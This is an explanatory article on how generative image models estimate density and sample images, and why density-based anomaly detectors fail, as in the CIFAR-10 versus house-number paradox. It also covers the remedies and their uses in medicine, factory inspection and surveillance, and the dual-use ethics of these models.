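# Dual use of generative image models and anomaly detection: safety, surveillance, art and deception

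## What a generative image model learns, and what dual use means

A generative image model is a neural network that developers fit to a large collection of images so that it can produce new ones resembling them. The network has to represent, in some form, which images are probable and which are not. Some models can use the same fitted network to rate how unusual any image is. A hospital might use that rating to catch a faulty scan, and a police force might use it to single out somebody on a street camera. The new images are useful to illustrators and also to people who forge photographs. "Dual use" usually describes a technology that serves both good and bad ends. Generative image models appear to fit that description well, but whether they do depends on what the model computes, which differs a good deal from one kind of model to another.

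### Density, scoring and sampling

There are only 16 possible two-by-two-pixel images in which each pixel is black or white. In a collection of 1,000 such images, 360 might show a black row above a white row, and 2 might show a diagonal, with black at top left and bottom right. The simplest model is a table of frequencies, which gives the first image a probability of 0.36 and the second a probability of 0.002. These probabilities are written p(x), where x is the image.

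Sampling means drawing an image at random in proportion to p(x). The toy model will produce the black-over-white image about 36 times in 100 draws and the diagonal about once in 500. To score an image, the model takes it as input and returns p(x), or more often −log p(x), which is larger for rarer images. With natural logarithms, the black-over-white image scores 1.02 and the diagonal scores 6.21.

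Counting soon fails as images get larger. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3010 possible versions, so practically every new photograph is missing from the collection, and the table would give it a probability of zero. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that can assign some probability to images outside the collection. In the most direct form of training, developers adjust the network to make the average of −log p(x) over the training images as small as they can. Total probability must be 1, so raising p(x) for one kind of image lowers it for others.

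*Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, points out that a flexible enough network, if unconstrained, ends up putting all its probability on the exact training images. Developers therefore have to build in assumptions about how pictures vary. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) makes the related point that innumerable distributions are compatible with any training set, and that model designs differ in the assumptions they use to choose among them. So p(x) depends on the design as well as on the pictures, and two models fitted to the same collection can differ in which images they score as unusual.

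For pixels that vary continuously, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume around x. It can exceed 1, and its absolute size means little, so scoring compares one image's density with another's.

### Which models can do both jobs

*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) sorts the prominent models into five families and names the same two tasks, generating samples and computing probability density. All five families can generate samples, but they differ in their ability to compute density.

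| Family | How it produces an image | Samples? | Density of a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones | Yes | Exact |
| Normalizing flow | Turns noise into an image by reversible steps | Yes | Exact |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | Decodes a short random code into an image | Yes | Lower bound |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Turns noise into an image with a network trained to fool a second network | Yes | None |
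| Diffusion model | Removes noise step by step | Yes | Lower bound or numerical estimate |

Autoregressive models show the link between the two jobs most plainly, because they use one set of learned numbers for both. In the toy case, suppose the top-left pixel is black with probability 0.8. Given that, the top-right pixel is black with probability 0.75. Given both, the bottom-left is white with probability 0.75, and given all three, the last pixel is white with probability 0.8. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.36, the density of the black-over-white image. To sample an image, a computer tosses four weighted coins in the same order, weighting each by the model's conditional probability given the pixels already drawn.

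A normalizing flow gets there by another route. It is a function f that turns an image into a point of simple random noise, and every step of f is reversible. The density is

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det(∂f/∂x)|

where p_Z is the known density of the noise and the second factor corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space near x. Running f forwards scores an image, and running it backwards from random noise produces one. Kobyzev and Prince (2019), in *Normalizing Flows*, describe both operations as potentially "efficient and exact".

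With a VAE, p(x) is a sum over all the codes that might have produced x, and nobody can compute that sum in practice. Training instead maximises a lower bound on log p(x), and *Machine Learning* cautions that the gap between the two can be large. A GAN has no usable density. Its generator typically starts from far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the images it can make form a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Nearly every real photograph lies off it and gets a density of zero.

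Sources disagree about whether diffusion models give exact likelihoods. *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023) groups them with VAEs, as giving only a lower bound. *Machine Learning* says they give exact log-likelihoods, because a diffusion model has an equivalent form that carries noise to image along a smooth path with no further randomness, and the density can be calculated from how nearby paths spread or contract. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The equivalent form defines an exact density, but a computer has to approximate the path in small steps, so the likelihood it calculates for any one image is an estimate.

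For some years, the model families that computed density well did not make the best pictures. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 models on a standard set of small colour photographs. It measured image quality by the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Glow, a flow with exact density, scored 45.99, while StyleGAN2, a GAN with no density, scored 2.42 and the best diffusion model scored 2.20. People who wanted attractive pictures had good reason to give up exact density, and many did. *Multi-Flow* (2025), which presents a detector for factory inspection, notes that flows have fallen out of favour for many generative tasks but keep a niche where people need exact probabilities.

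The claim that one capability serves both image generation and anomaly detection is strictly true for autoregressive models and flows. For VAEs and diffusion models it relies on an approximation, and for GANs it is false if the capability is density estimation.

Popular image generators are even further from the textbook picture. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Each image is a sample, and the user gets no density with it. Outsiders often cannot tell which family of model a product uses. OpenAI described its earlier GPT-4o generator as autoregressive, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. For Images 2.0, it declined to say whether the design was diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Hybrids are also common. *HiDream-O1-Image*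 (2026) presents a diffusion model that works directly on pixels as a departure from systems that rely on a separate VAE. When a diffusion model works on a VAE's compressed code, any density it yields is a density of codes, and converting that to the density of a photograph takes further work that users of the product don't do.

### Anomaly detection and how to measure it

Anomaly detection means flagging inputs that differ from what is normal in the training data. The usual reason for doing it this way, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images*, explain, is that faulty examples are rare, hard to collect and irregular in shape, colour and size. An ordinary classifier would have too few of them to train on. A density-based detector avoids the problem by fitting a model to normal images only and then flagging a new image when its density, or a score derived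 from it, is abnormal. (Low density is a less dependable sign of strangeness than one would expect, and a model can give foreign images a higher density than its own training images.)

Plenty of detectors do without density. Yang and colleagues describe three other approaches:

- One-class classification draws a boundary around the normal images and flags whatever falls outside.
- Reconstruction methods compress an image, rebuild it and measure the error, on the assumption that a network trained on normal images will rebuild odd ones badly.
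- Self-supervised methods train a network on an invented task, such as working out how far somebody has rotated a picture, and flag images on which it does poorly.

A GAN can support an anomaly detector even though it provides no density. The detector searches for the closest image the generator can make and measures how much the real image differs from it. A one-class detector may be unable to generate images. Scoring and sampling are therefore less closely linked than the mathematics of flows suggests.

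Whatever the method, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose four normal images get unusualness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three anomalies get 4, 6 and 9. A threshold of 3.5 catches all three anomalies but also flags the normal image at 5. The false alarm rate, the share of normal images that the system flags, is one in four. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false alarm but misses the anomaly at 4.

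Researchers who want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal case. The example contains twelve such pairs, and the detector orders eleven correctly, so its AUROC is about 92%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. *InFlow* (2021) uses AUROC to judge how well a flow's likelihood separates foreign inputs from normal ones.

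A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical to use. If one in every 10,000 images contains a real anomaly, a detector that catches every anomaly but has a 1% false alarm rate will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. On a production line, this leads to some wasted inspections, but if the images show people, the detector wrongly flags about 100 of them for each real anomaly.

### Two meanings of dual use

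Export law uses "dual use" for items with both civil and military applications. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) quotes US regulations that add terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side. In research ethics, the term refers to a dilemma between high benefit and high risk, whether or not the work has a military application. This meaning comes mostly from biology, where the dispute was over work such as altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals.

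The ethical meaning of dual use can easily become too broad. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is necessary in daily life and accounts for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold its manufacturer responsible. They suggest calling a technology dual use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. An image generator that produces billions of images a week meets the condition of scale, but evidence from actual cases is needed to establish how much of the harm is demonstrable.

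*Thorny Roses* (2023), written for researchers in language processing, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended harms and tools whose main purpose is harmful. Forging a photograph with a program made for illustrators counts as dual use under this definition. A scan reader that misses tumours by mistake would not count, and neither would a camera system designed for watching crowds, since that is its primary use. The definition is tidy, but it would exclude much of the surveillance debate.

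American policy has added another meaning of "dual use". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of the term for AI and borrowed from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, on "dual-use foundation models". The order's examples are helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks, which are poor tests for an image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that neither of its two image models reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber capability, but warns that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated or altered images of things that never happened. The broad sense of dual use, meaning beneficial and harmful use, therefore fits image models, while the civil and military sense matters mainly for export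 rules.

### Four kinds of use

Scoring and sampling can each serve the two sorts of ends, which gives four kinds of use. Safety systems and surveillance both use scoring, the former to flag defects, lesions or inputs that a machine should not trust, and the latter to flag people or their behaviour. Art (here including design and illustration) and deception both use sampling. An artist presents the picture as something made, whereas a deceiver passes it off as a record of something that happened.

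The grid is only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues list factory defects, medical lesions and abnormal events in security video as applications of one technology, and researchers had already named safety and surveillance together in a 2020 impact statement, a short note on a paper's possible social effects. A camera that detects somebody lying on a railway track serves both purposes. How it is used depends largely on where it points and who acts on the alarm, and this can change after installation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in disaster relief, treats dual use as the movement of capabilities between settings and gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. Likewise, the same image can be art or deception depending only on its caption.

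Each operation can be used to protect or to harm. Bauer and Bindschaedler survey generated data that stands in for private records, which is a protective use of sampling, and generative models that help guess passwords.

The concern is that improving the welcome uses also makes the unwelcome ones cheaper and better, and that a developer may be unable to provide only the welcome ones. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop at Google, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

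How serious this is for images depends partly on how much surveillance products rely on generative models. If their detectors draw little on such models, better image generators will do little to improve the detectors, and holding generators back would not protect anyone from surveillance. The seriousness also depends on error rates outside the laboratory, what generators add to older ways of faking photographs, and who controls the model. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can refuse a request, but once it publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), anyone who downloads them can remove that restriction.

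## How a density score flags unusual images, and why it can fail

To set up a density-based detector, developers fit a generative model to most of their normal images and hold back the rest. They compute log p(x) for each held-back image and set a threshold that 95% of those scores exceed. With 1,000 held-back images, the threshold is just above the 50th-lowest score. The system then computes log p(x) for every new image and flags those that score below the threshold. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) describes 95% as a common choice. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) traces the method to Christopher Bishop, who described it in 1994.

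The threshold keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%, as long as new normal images resemble the old ones. The developers used no anomalies to set the threshold, so they can't tell from it how many anomalies the detector will catch. They are assuming that anomalies get lower densities than normal images do.

### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Researchers usually test that assumption by treating one public dataset as normal and another as anomalous. The standard pair is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. Both use images of 32 by 32 pixels, but people can easily tell them apart.

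Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs, then computed densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for images of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 colour values in an image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The new photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, that gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so an image at the house-number average has a density roughly 10^994 times that of an image at the photograph average. Even the training photographs averaged 3.386, which is a lower density than the house-number average.

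An autoregressive model and a VAE failed in the same way. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher density to house numbers than to faces. Averaging five separately trained models barely changed the result, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The failure depends on which dataset the model is trained on, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

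The house numbers score higher partly because they have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. Similarly, a bell curve fitted to adults' heights peaks at the average, so a group of people who are all of average height would score higher than the general population. Nalisnick and colleagues derived this result for a restricted kind of flow, using an approximation they call crude. It implies that pulling every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's density, and they found that it did for both datasets. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

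This seems to be mostly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it seldom appears in tables of data, and criticises earlier work for never defining precisely when such behaviour counts as a failure.

### Smoothness dominates the score

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 8.8% for this failure. The detector scored the CIFAR-10 photograph as more unusual than the house number in about 91 of every 100 pairs, whereas guessing would do so in about 50. Flagging high densities instead would correct most of these pairs but worsen the results on some other datasets. The same model correctly scores photographs of rooms and other scenes as more unusual than CIFAR-10 photographs 69.3% of the time, and the reversed rule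 would cut that to 30.7%.

One explanation is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and a network learns this regularity from any collection of photographs. The regularity affects the score at every pixel, while the identity of the object changes the total score only slightly. Images of house numbers are smoother than most photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict from one another and the network assigns them a higher density, whatever they show.

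Several experiments support this account:

- Schirrmeister and colleagues built a crude score from nothing but the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. It had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the scores of the full Glow models.
- They trained small Glow models on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, too small to hold most whole objects. The correlation with the full model rose above 0.95.
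- They split images into amplitudes (how strong the coarse and fine patterns are) and phases (where the patterns sit, which carries most of the recognisable shape), then combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The density followed the image that supplied the amplitudes, with a correlation above 0.8. For the image whose shape a person would recognise, the correlation was below 0.05.
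- Full Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on two other collections ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96.

The last result is the most damaging for a detector. If a model trained on house numbers and a model trained on frogs and ships assign high probability to the same images, the score depends very little on their training data.

A further test showed that a better density model can be a worse detector. Glow uses convolutional layers, which process an image through small local windows. Replacing them with layers that connect every pixel to every other worsened the density fit on pictures of clothing from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but raised the AUROC against handwritten digits from 15% to 81%. The test covered only one pair of small grey datasets.

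### Subtracting what all photographs share

If every model learns the same smoothness, a second model can be used to remove it. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one Glow model on the normal images and another on 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge general collection, and scored each image by the likelihood ratio

log [p_in(x) / p_g(x)] = log p_in(x) − log p_g(x)

where p_in is the density from the normal images and p_g is the density from the general ones. A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose a house number gets a log density of −5,100 from the CIFAR-10 model and −5,000 from the general model, while a photograph of a frog gets −7,300 and −7,400. On the first model alone, the house number looks far more normal. After subtraction it scores −100 and the frog scores +100, which is the right order.

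This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 8.8% to 93.9%. But the two models need to match. When the general model was an autoregressive network instead of another Glow, the AUROC fell to 16.6%, because the two designs capture smoothness differently. An earlier proposal replaced the general model with the size of the image's PNG file, since smooth images compress well, and reached 75.4%.

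The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs from 100 other categories. The raw score reached 51.7% and the ratio 66.8%. With the roles reversed, so that CIFAR-100 was normal and CIFAR-10 foreign, the ratio reached only 52.8%. Removing the effect of smoothness helps when the foreign images differ in smoothness, but when both sets are ordinary photographs of objects, the ratio has to distinguish the objects themselves, which it does poorly.

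The other method needs no second model. Glow processes an image in three stages, or scales, and sets aside part of its code at each one, so the log density is a sum of three contributions:

log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

The first two cover mostly fine local detail. The third covers what remains at a resolution of 4 by 4, which is mostly the overall shape. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped only this last part of the code between a photograph and a house number, the object in the picture changed with it. Scoring with c₃ alone, which discards most of the density, gave 92.9% against house numbers and 60.0% against CIFAR-100.

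### Why a perfect density would not be enough

The failures described so far might come from the models, which learn too much about texture and too little about objects. But Le Lan and Dinh showed that the detector could fail even if developers had the exact density of the data, with no estimation error.

Because a density is relative to volume, it depends on how one chooses to write the data down. Let f be any reversible function that turns a description x into another description z = f(x). The density of z is

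p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

This change-of-variables formula is the one for flows, rearranged: the density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f squeezes it.

Whether a density score flags a value as unusual can depend on how the value is recorded. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. Then x = 0.1 has density 0.2 and x = 0.9 has density 1.8, so the lower value looks more unusual. If we record z = x² instead, the change of variables divides 2x by 2x, so every value has density 1 and none looks unusual. If we record z = x⁴, the density becomes 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²). The density is then 50 at x = 0.1 and 0.62 at x = 0.9, which reverses the original order. A detector that keeps 95% of normal cases would flag x below 0.224 under the original description and x above 0.975 under the last one. The objects are the same, and converting between the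 descriptions loses no information.

Le Lan and Dinh proved in general that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of description can give the data any pattern of densities. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without altering the overall distribution. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a chapter on image analysis for tasks such as labelling road scenes, makes the related point that there is always an equivalent description in which every data point has the same −log p(x).

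Le Lan and Dinh point out that cameras, downsampling and other processing already transform images in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, though they largely concede that nobody stores photographs in a format chosen to fool a detector. They also built an example that uses plain pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white specks. But the blacks spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white, so black and white have equal density, and a perfect density-based detector flags only the grey.

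A better objection is that digital images consist of whole numbers, so they have true probabilities, which do not change when a file is rewritten reversibly. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their formula does not carry over directly to this case, but somebody still had to choose how finely to divide colour and space, and a different choice gives different probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about whether the distributions of normal and foreign images overlap at all. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers zero probability, a perfect model would catch every one, and the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found would be due to bad estimation. Other researchers working at the same time took that view. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the distributions overlap, and that intuitions about such high-dimensional spaces are unreliable.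 Their result shows that eliminating estimation errors would not guarantee a working detector, though the experiments on smoothness suggest that these errors matter a great deal.

### Typicality

Before Le Lan and Dinh published their argument, some of the researchers who had found the house-number failure proposed a different repair. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that samples can almost never fall at a distribution's densest point.

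If 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where all of them are 0. A sample's distance from this centre is nearly always within a unit or two of √1000, or about 31.6. The centre has about e^500 times the density of a point at that distance, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples almost never land there.

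This suggests flagging an image when its log density is unusual in either direction. A typicality test computes the average of −log p(x) over normal data, known as the entropy H, and flags x when

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

for some chosen margin ε. In the example, H is about 1,419 and samples typically fall within a few dozen of it. The centre scores 919, so the test flags it, even though a plain density threshold would treat it as the most normal point of all.

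The idea also explains why a model can give high density to images it never generates. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images, yet its samples never resemble house numbers, because these occupy too small a part of the space for random draws to land there.

The test detected unusual images best in groups, which makes it less useful for checking a single image, such as a hospital scan. With CIFAR-10 as normal and a false alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR photographs peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so a threshold on either side could not separate them.

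The theory is also less well established for photographs than for bell curves. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that mathematicians have proved this clustering around a typical value only for certain well-behaved distributions, and the result is hard to extend to photographs in general.

The reparametrisation argument also applies to typicality. In the description z = x², every value has density 1, so −log p is 0 everywhere and its average is 0. Every value is therefore perfectly typical, and the test flags nothing. The test also fails when a normal point is exchanged with an anomaly, because their densities are swapped while the entropy stays the same.

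### What people have to add

Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state their prior knowledge openly, not to give up on anomaly detection. Likelihood ratios are one way to do this. Changing how the data are described divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the small example, dividing p(x) = 2x by an even background on the original scale gives 0.2 for x = 0.1 and 1.8 for x = 0.9, and these ratios stay the same after switching to x² or x⁴. The drawback is that somebody has to specify the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed.

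Plain density scoring implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC when this is true. Images drawn evenly from pixel space look like television static, so a detector that uses pixel density is ideal for catching static, but real anomalies are mostly other photographs.

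Järve and colleagues therefore fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, instead of to the pixels. The density of these features gave 93.3% against house numbers and 86.5% against CIFAR-100. The second figure is a large improvement on the likelihood ratio, and it supports their view that the usefulness of density depends on the space in which it is measured. But the classifier learned which differences between pictures matter from human labels, so much of the information behind the score came from those labels. Measuring the distance to similar training images in the same feature space did about as well, at 92.7% and 89.7%, without estimating a density.

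The method also performed poorly on ImageNet-200, a set of more varied photographs in 200 classes. It scored 52.2%, close to guessing, at telling these photographs from similar foreign images, while a simple bell curve fitted to the same features scored 70.9%. This suggests that the diffusion model's poor fit was more to blame than the features, and Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small.

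A flow's density scores can also be corrected with information from outside the flow, but it isn't clear how much the flow then contributes. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each image with a memory bank of normal ones and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. The extra disturbance lowers the density of foreign images below that of normal ones, as expected. This order stayed correct even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, so in that version the information about what the image shows must come from the comparison with the memory bank.

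Developers can also provide examples of anomalies. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a training penalty that lowered the density of general photographs, and the likelihood ratio's detection performance rose to 98.6% against house numbers and 84.5% against CIFAR-100. Hofmann and colleagues used example anomalies to train a classifier rather than a generative model, and set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. Their detector missed an average of only 0.92% of foreign images when CIFAR-10 was the normal set, but 36.60% when the normal set was ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Example anomalies help most when developers can roughly predict what real anomalies will look like.

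### Scores from diffusion models

Most image generators that people now use rely on diffusion, but a diffusion model's plain density does not make a better detector. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) measured an AUROC of 54.5% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and an average of 58.4% over 12 pairings of four datasets.

Reconstruction works better. The detector adds noise to an image, has the diffusion model remove it, and measures the difference between the result and the original. One such method reached 94.4% against house numbers but only 61.8% against CIFAR-100. Javid and colleagues explain that a small error means an image is easy to clean up, but not necessarily normal. They imagine normal images lying on two parallel sheets and foreign images on a third sheet halfway between. Under heavy noise, a normal image could have come from either outer sheet, so the guess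 with the smallest expected error is the average of the two. That average lies on the middle sheet, so foreign images get a smaller error than normal ones.

The model's uncertainty between the two sheets is still detectable, because a small nudge to the noisy image can shift the guess a long way. *EigenScore* (2025) measures this uncertainty as the spread of clean images that could have produced the noisy one. DUO measures it inside the network by nudging the noisy image in 32 random directions and recording how strongly an intermediate layer responds. It then combines the strongest responses with the reconstruction error. Over the 12 pairings, DUO averaged 89.7% against 83.8% for *EigenScore*, and took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 9.48.

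The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal set. The experiments used different networks and set-ups, so gaps of a few points between sources mean little.

| Score | Source | Against house numbers | Against CIFAR-100 | Help beyond the normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow density | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 8.8% | 51.7% | None |
| Glow, final scale only | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 92.9% | 60.0% | None |
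| Glow likelihood ratio | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 93.9% | 66.8% | General photographs |
| Likelihood ratio with training penalty | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 98.6% | 84.5% | General photographs as example anomalies |
| Diffusion density, pixels | Javid and colleagues | 54.5% | 55.8% | None |
| Diffusion density, classifier features | Järve and colleagues | 93.3% | 86.5% | Class labels |
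| EigenScore | Javid and colleagues | 81.0% | 88.0% | None |
| DUO | Javid and colleagues | 98.6% | 87.6% | None |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a generative model can be a good detector without labels or example anomalies. However, neither method uses p(x) as its score, and the results are weaker on some datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, DUO scores 65.7% against CIFAR-10 and 54.4% against celebrity faces, where an older diffusion method reached 88.7%. DUO also needs a rule for choosing which layer to examine, and it picks the one that best separates normal images from their rotated and flipped copies. This is reasonable for photographs of objects that usually appear upright, such as trucks, but would make less sense for microscope images, which have no right way up.

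### Who decides what is normal

In all these benchmarks, an image counts as anomalous because researchers took it from a different dataset. CIFAR-10's truck class leaves out pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100, so a detector that accepts a pickup as a truck gets a lower score. In a test on brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues counted one type of MRI scan as normal and three other types as anomalous, whether or not a scan showed disease. Neither definition of an anomaly is wrong, but researchers chose them rather than deriving them from mathematics.

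Anyone who uses a detector makes the same kind of choice. A hospital that trains its detector on scans from healthy adults may get alarms for healthy children. A street camera whose normal footage includes no wheelchair users may flag one who passes. The operator can add such cases to the normal data or leave them out, and can pick features that respond to clothing, to movement or to neither. Some choices are made long before anyone computes a density. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for colour calibration.

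A good image generator is therefore not automatically a good surveillance or safety tool. To turn it into either, somebody has to define what counts as normal, and that person is responsible for part of what the system flags. Inspecting the trained model is also not enough to find out whom or what a detector will single out. Le Lan and Dinh warn that somebody could manipulate the results by changing the representation without changing the model. An inspector would also need to see the normal data, the representation and the threshold.

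## Anomaly detection as a safety tool

An anomaly detector prevents harm only if somebody acts on its alarm, for example by looking again at a scan or taking a part off the production line. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to count missed tumours or faulty parts with and without the detector. They have mostly measured how well a detector separates normal images from unusual ones in a stored collection, which is easier.

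### Medical images

Generative detectors in medicine mostly work by reconstruction. A model trained only on healthy livers can't reproduce a tumour, so its closest reconstruction of a diseased scan has ordinary tissue in the tumour's place. The difference between the two images marks the lesion. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the scan and 110 in the reconstruction, its squared error is 8,100, while a pixel that goes from 112 to 110 has a squared error of 4. The average error gives a score for the whole scan, and the radiologist can look where the error is largest.

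This works even with a GAN, which does not compute a probability density, as long as the model is not so flexible that it copies the tumour as well, or so crude that it gets healthy tissue wrong. One generative detector separated normal chest X-rays from those with opacities (cloudy areas in the lungs) with an AUROC of 84%, but its AUROC was only 70% for X-rays with other abnormalities.

Reconstruction can also help people check other AI systems. A program that outlines the liver on CT scans had failed on patients with metal stents or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, because its training scans contained neither. Researchers using scans from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas trained the GAN StyleGAN2 on about 137,000 slices of abdominal CT scans. When they tested it on slices showing surgical needles or ascites, it replaced these with liver tissue. In each slice, the researchers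 picked out the square with the largest reconstruction error, which covered one-sixteenth of the image. This square contained ascites in 93% of the slices with ascites, and a needle or the streaks around it in 70% of the slices with needles. Across six kinds of unusual slice, including brains and pelvises, the average AUROC was 86%.

The same team used the method to check the quality of images submitted to a research repository. They trained a second GAN on 112,120 chest X-rays from one collection and tested it on 2,036 from another, where its average AUROC was 82%. The AUROC was 98% for X-rays processed with an edge filter, but only 63% for images that showed no anatomy. Six of those 13 images were plain black, which the GAN reproduced easily. It generally detected added content better than missing content.

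The researchers tested the GAN on CT slices in which the needle or fluid was clearly visible. They showed that it can locate things already known to cause the liver program to fail, but not that it can find the cause of a new failure. Detectors that compare features can flag a problem scan efficiently but don't show which part of it caused the problem, so the GAN would be most useful for examining scans that a detector has already flagged. The researchers do not consider the GAN ready for clinical use, and they did not measure whether its warnings improve patients' treatment.

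### Factory inspection

Many leading detectors for factory inspection never produce an image. PatchCore, a widely copied design, compares small patches of a new photograph with patches from normal ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Normal-Abnormal Guided Generalist Anomaly Detection*, use a version of it as the first stage of a detector for both industrial parts and brain scans:

1. A network already trained on general photographs turns each patch of the normal images into a list of numbers, its features.
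2. The system stores these features in a memory bank.
3. For each patch of a new image, with features fᵢ, it finds the most similar stored patch and records the distance, sᵢ = min d(fᵢ, n) over all n in the bank.
4. It averages the highest 1% of these distances to score the whole image.

If a patch lies at distances of 0.40, 0.12 and 0.31 from three stored patches, its score is 0.12, the distance to the nearest one. Because the score measures distance rather than density, a harmless mark that appears on only one normal part in 1,000 still gets a low anomaly score, despite its low density, as long as the bank holds one example of it.

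In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) set the threshold without any defective parts. They build the memory bank from seven-eighths of the normal images and measure how far the remaining eighth is from it. The threshold is the 95th percentile of those distances, multiplied by 1.3 to 1.5. They also randomly brighten or darken the stored images by up to 20%, so that lighting changes are less likely to trigger an alarm.

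The best detectors have almost no room to improve on the standard benchmark, MVTec AD, which covers 15 kinds of product and surface. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a detector that reconstructs features instead of pixels, and it reached an AUROC of 99.67% on this benchmark. They then trained and tested it on the newer MVTec AD 2, which has eight products under at least four lighting conditions each. The AUROC fell to 63.39%, and the best setting they found raised it only to 65.75%. They shrank the test images to 392 by 392 pixels, which may have erased some of the finest defects.

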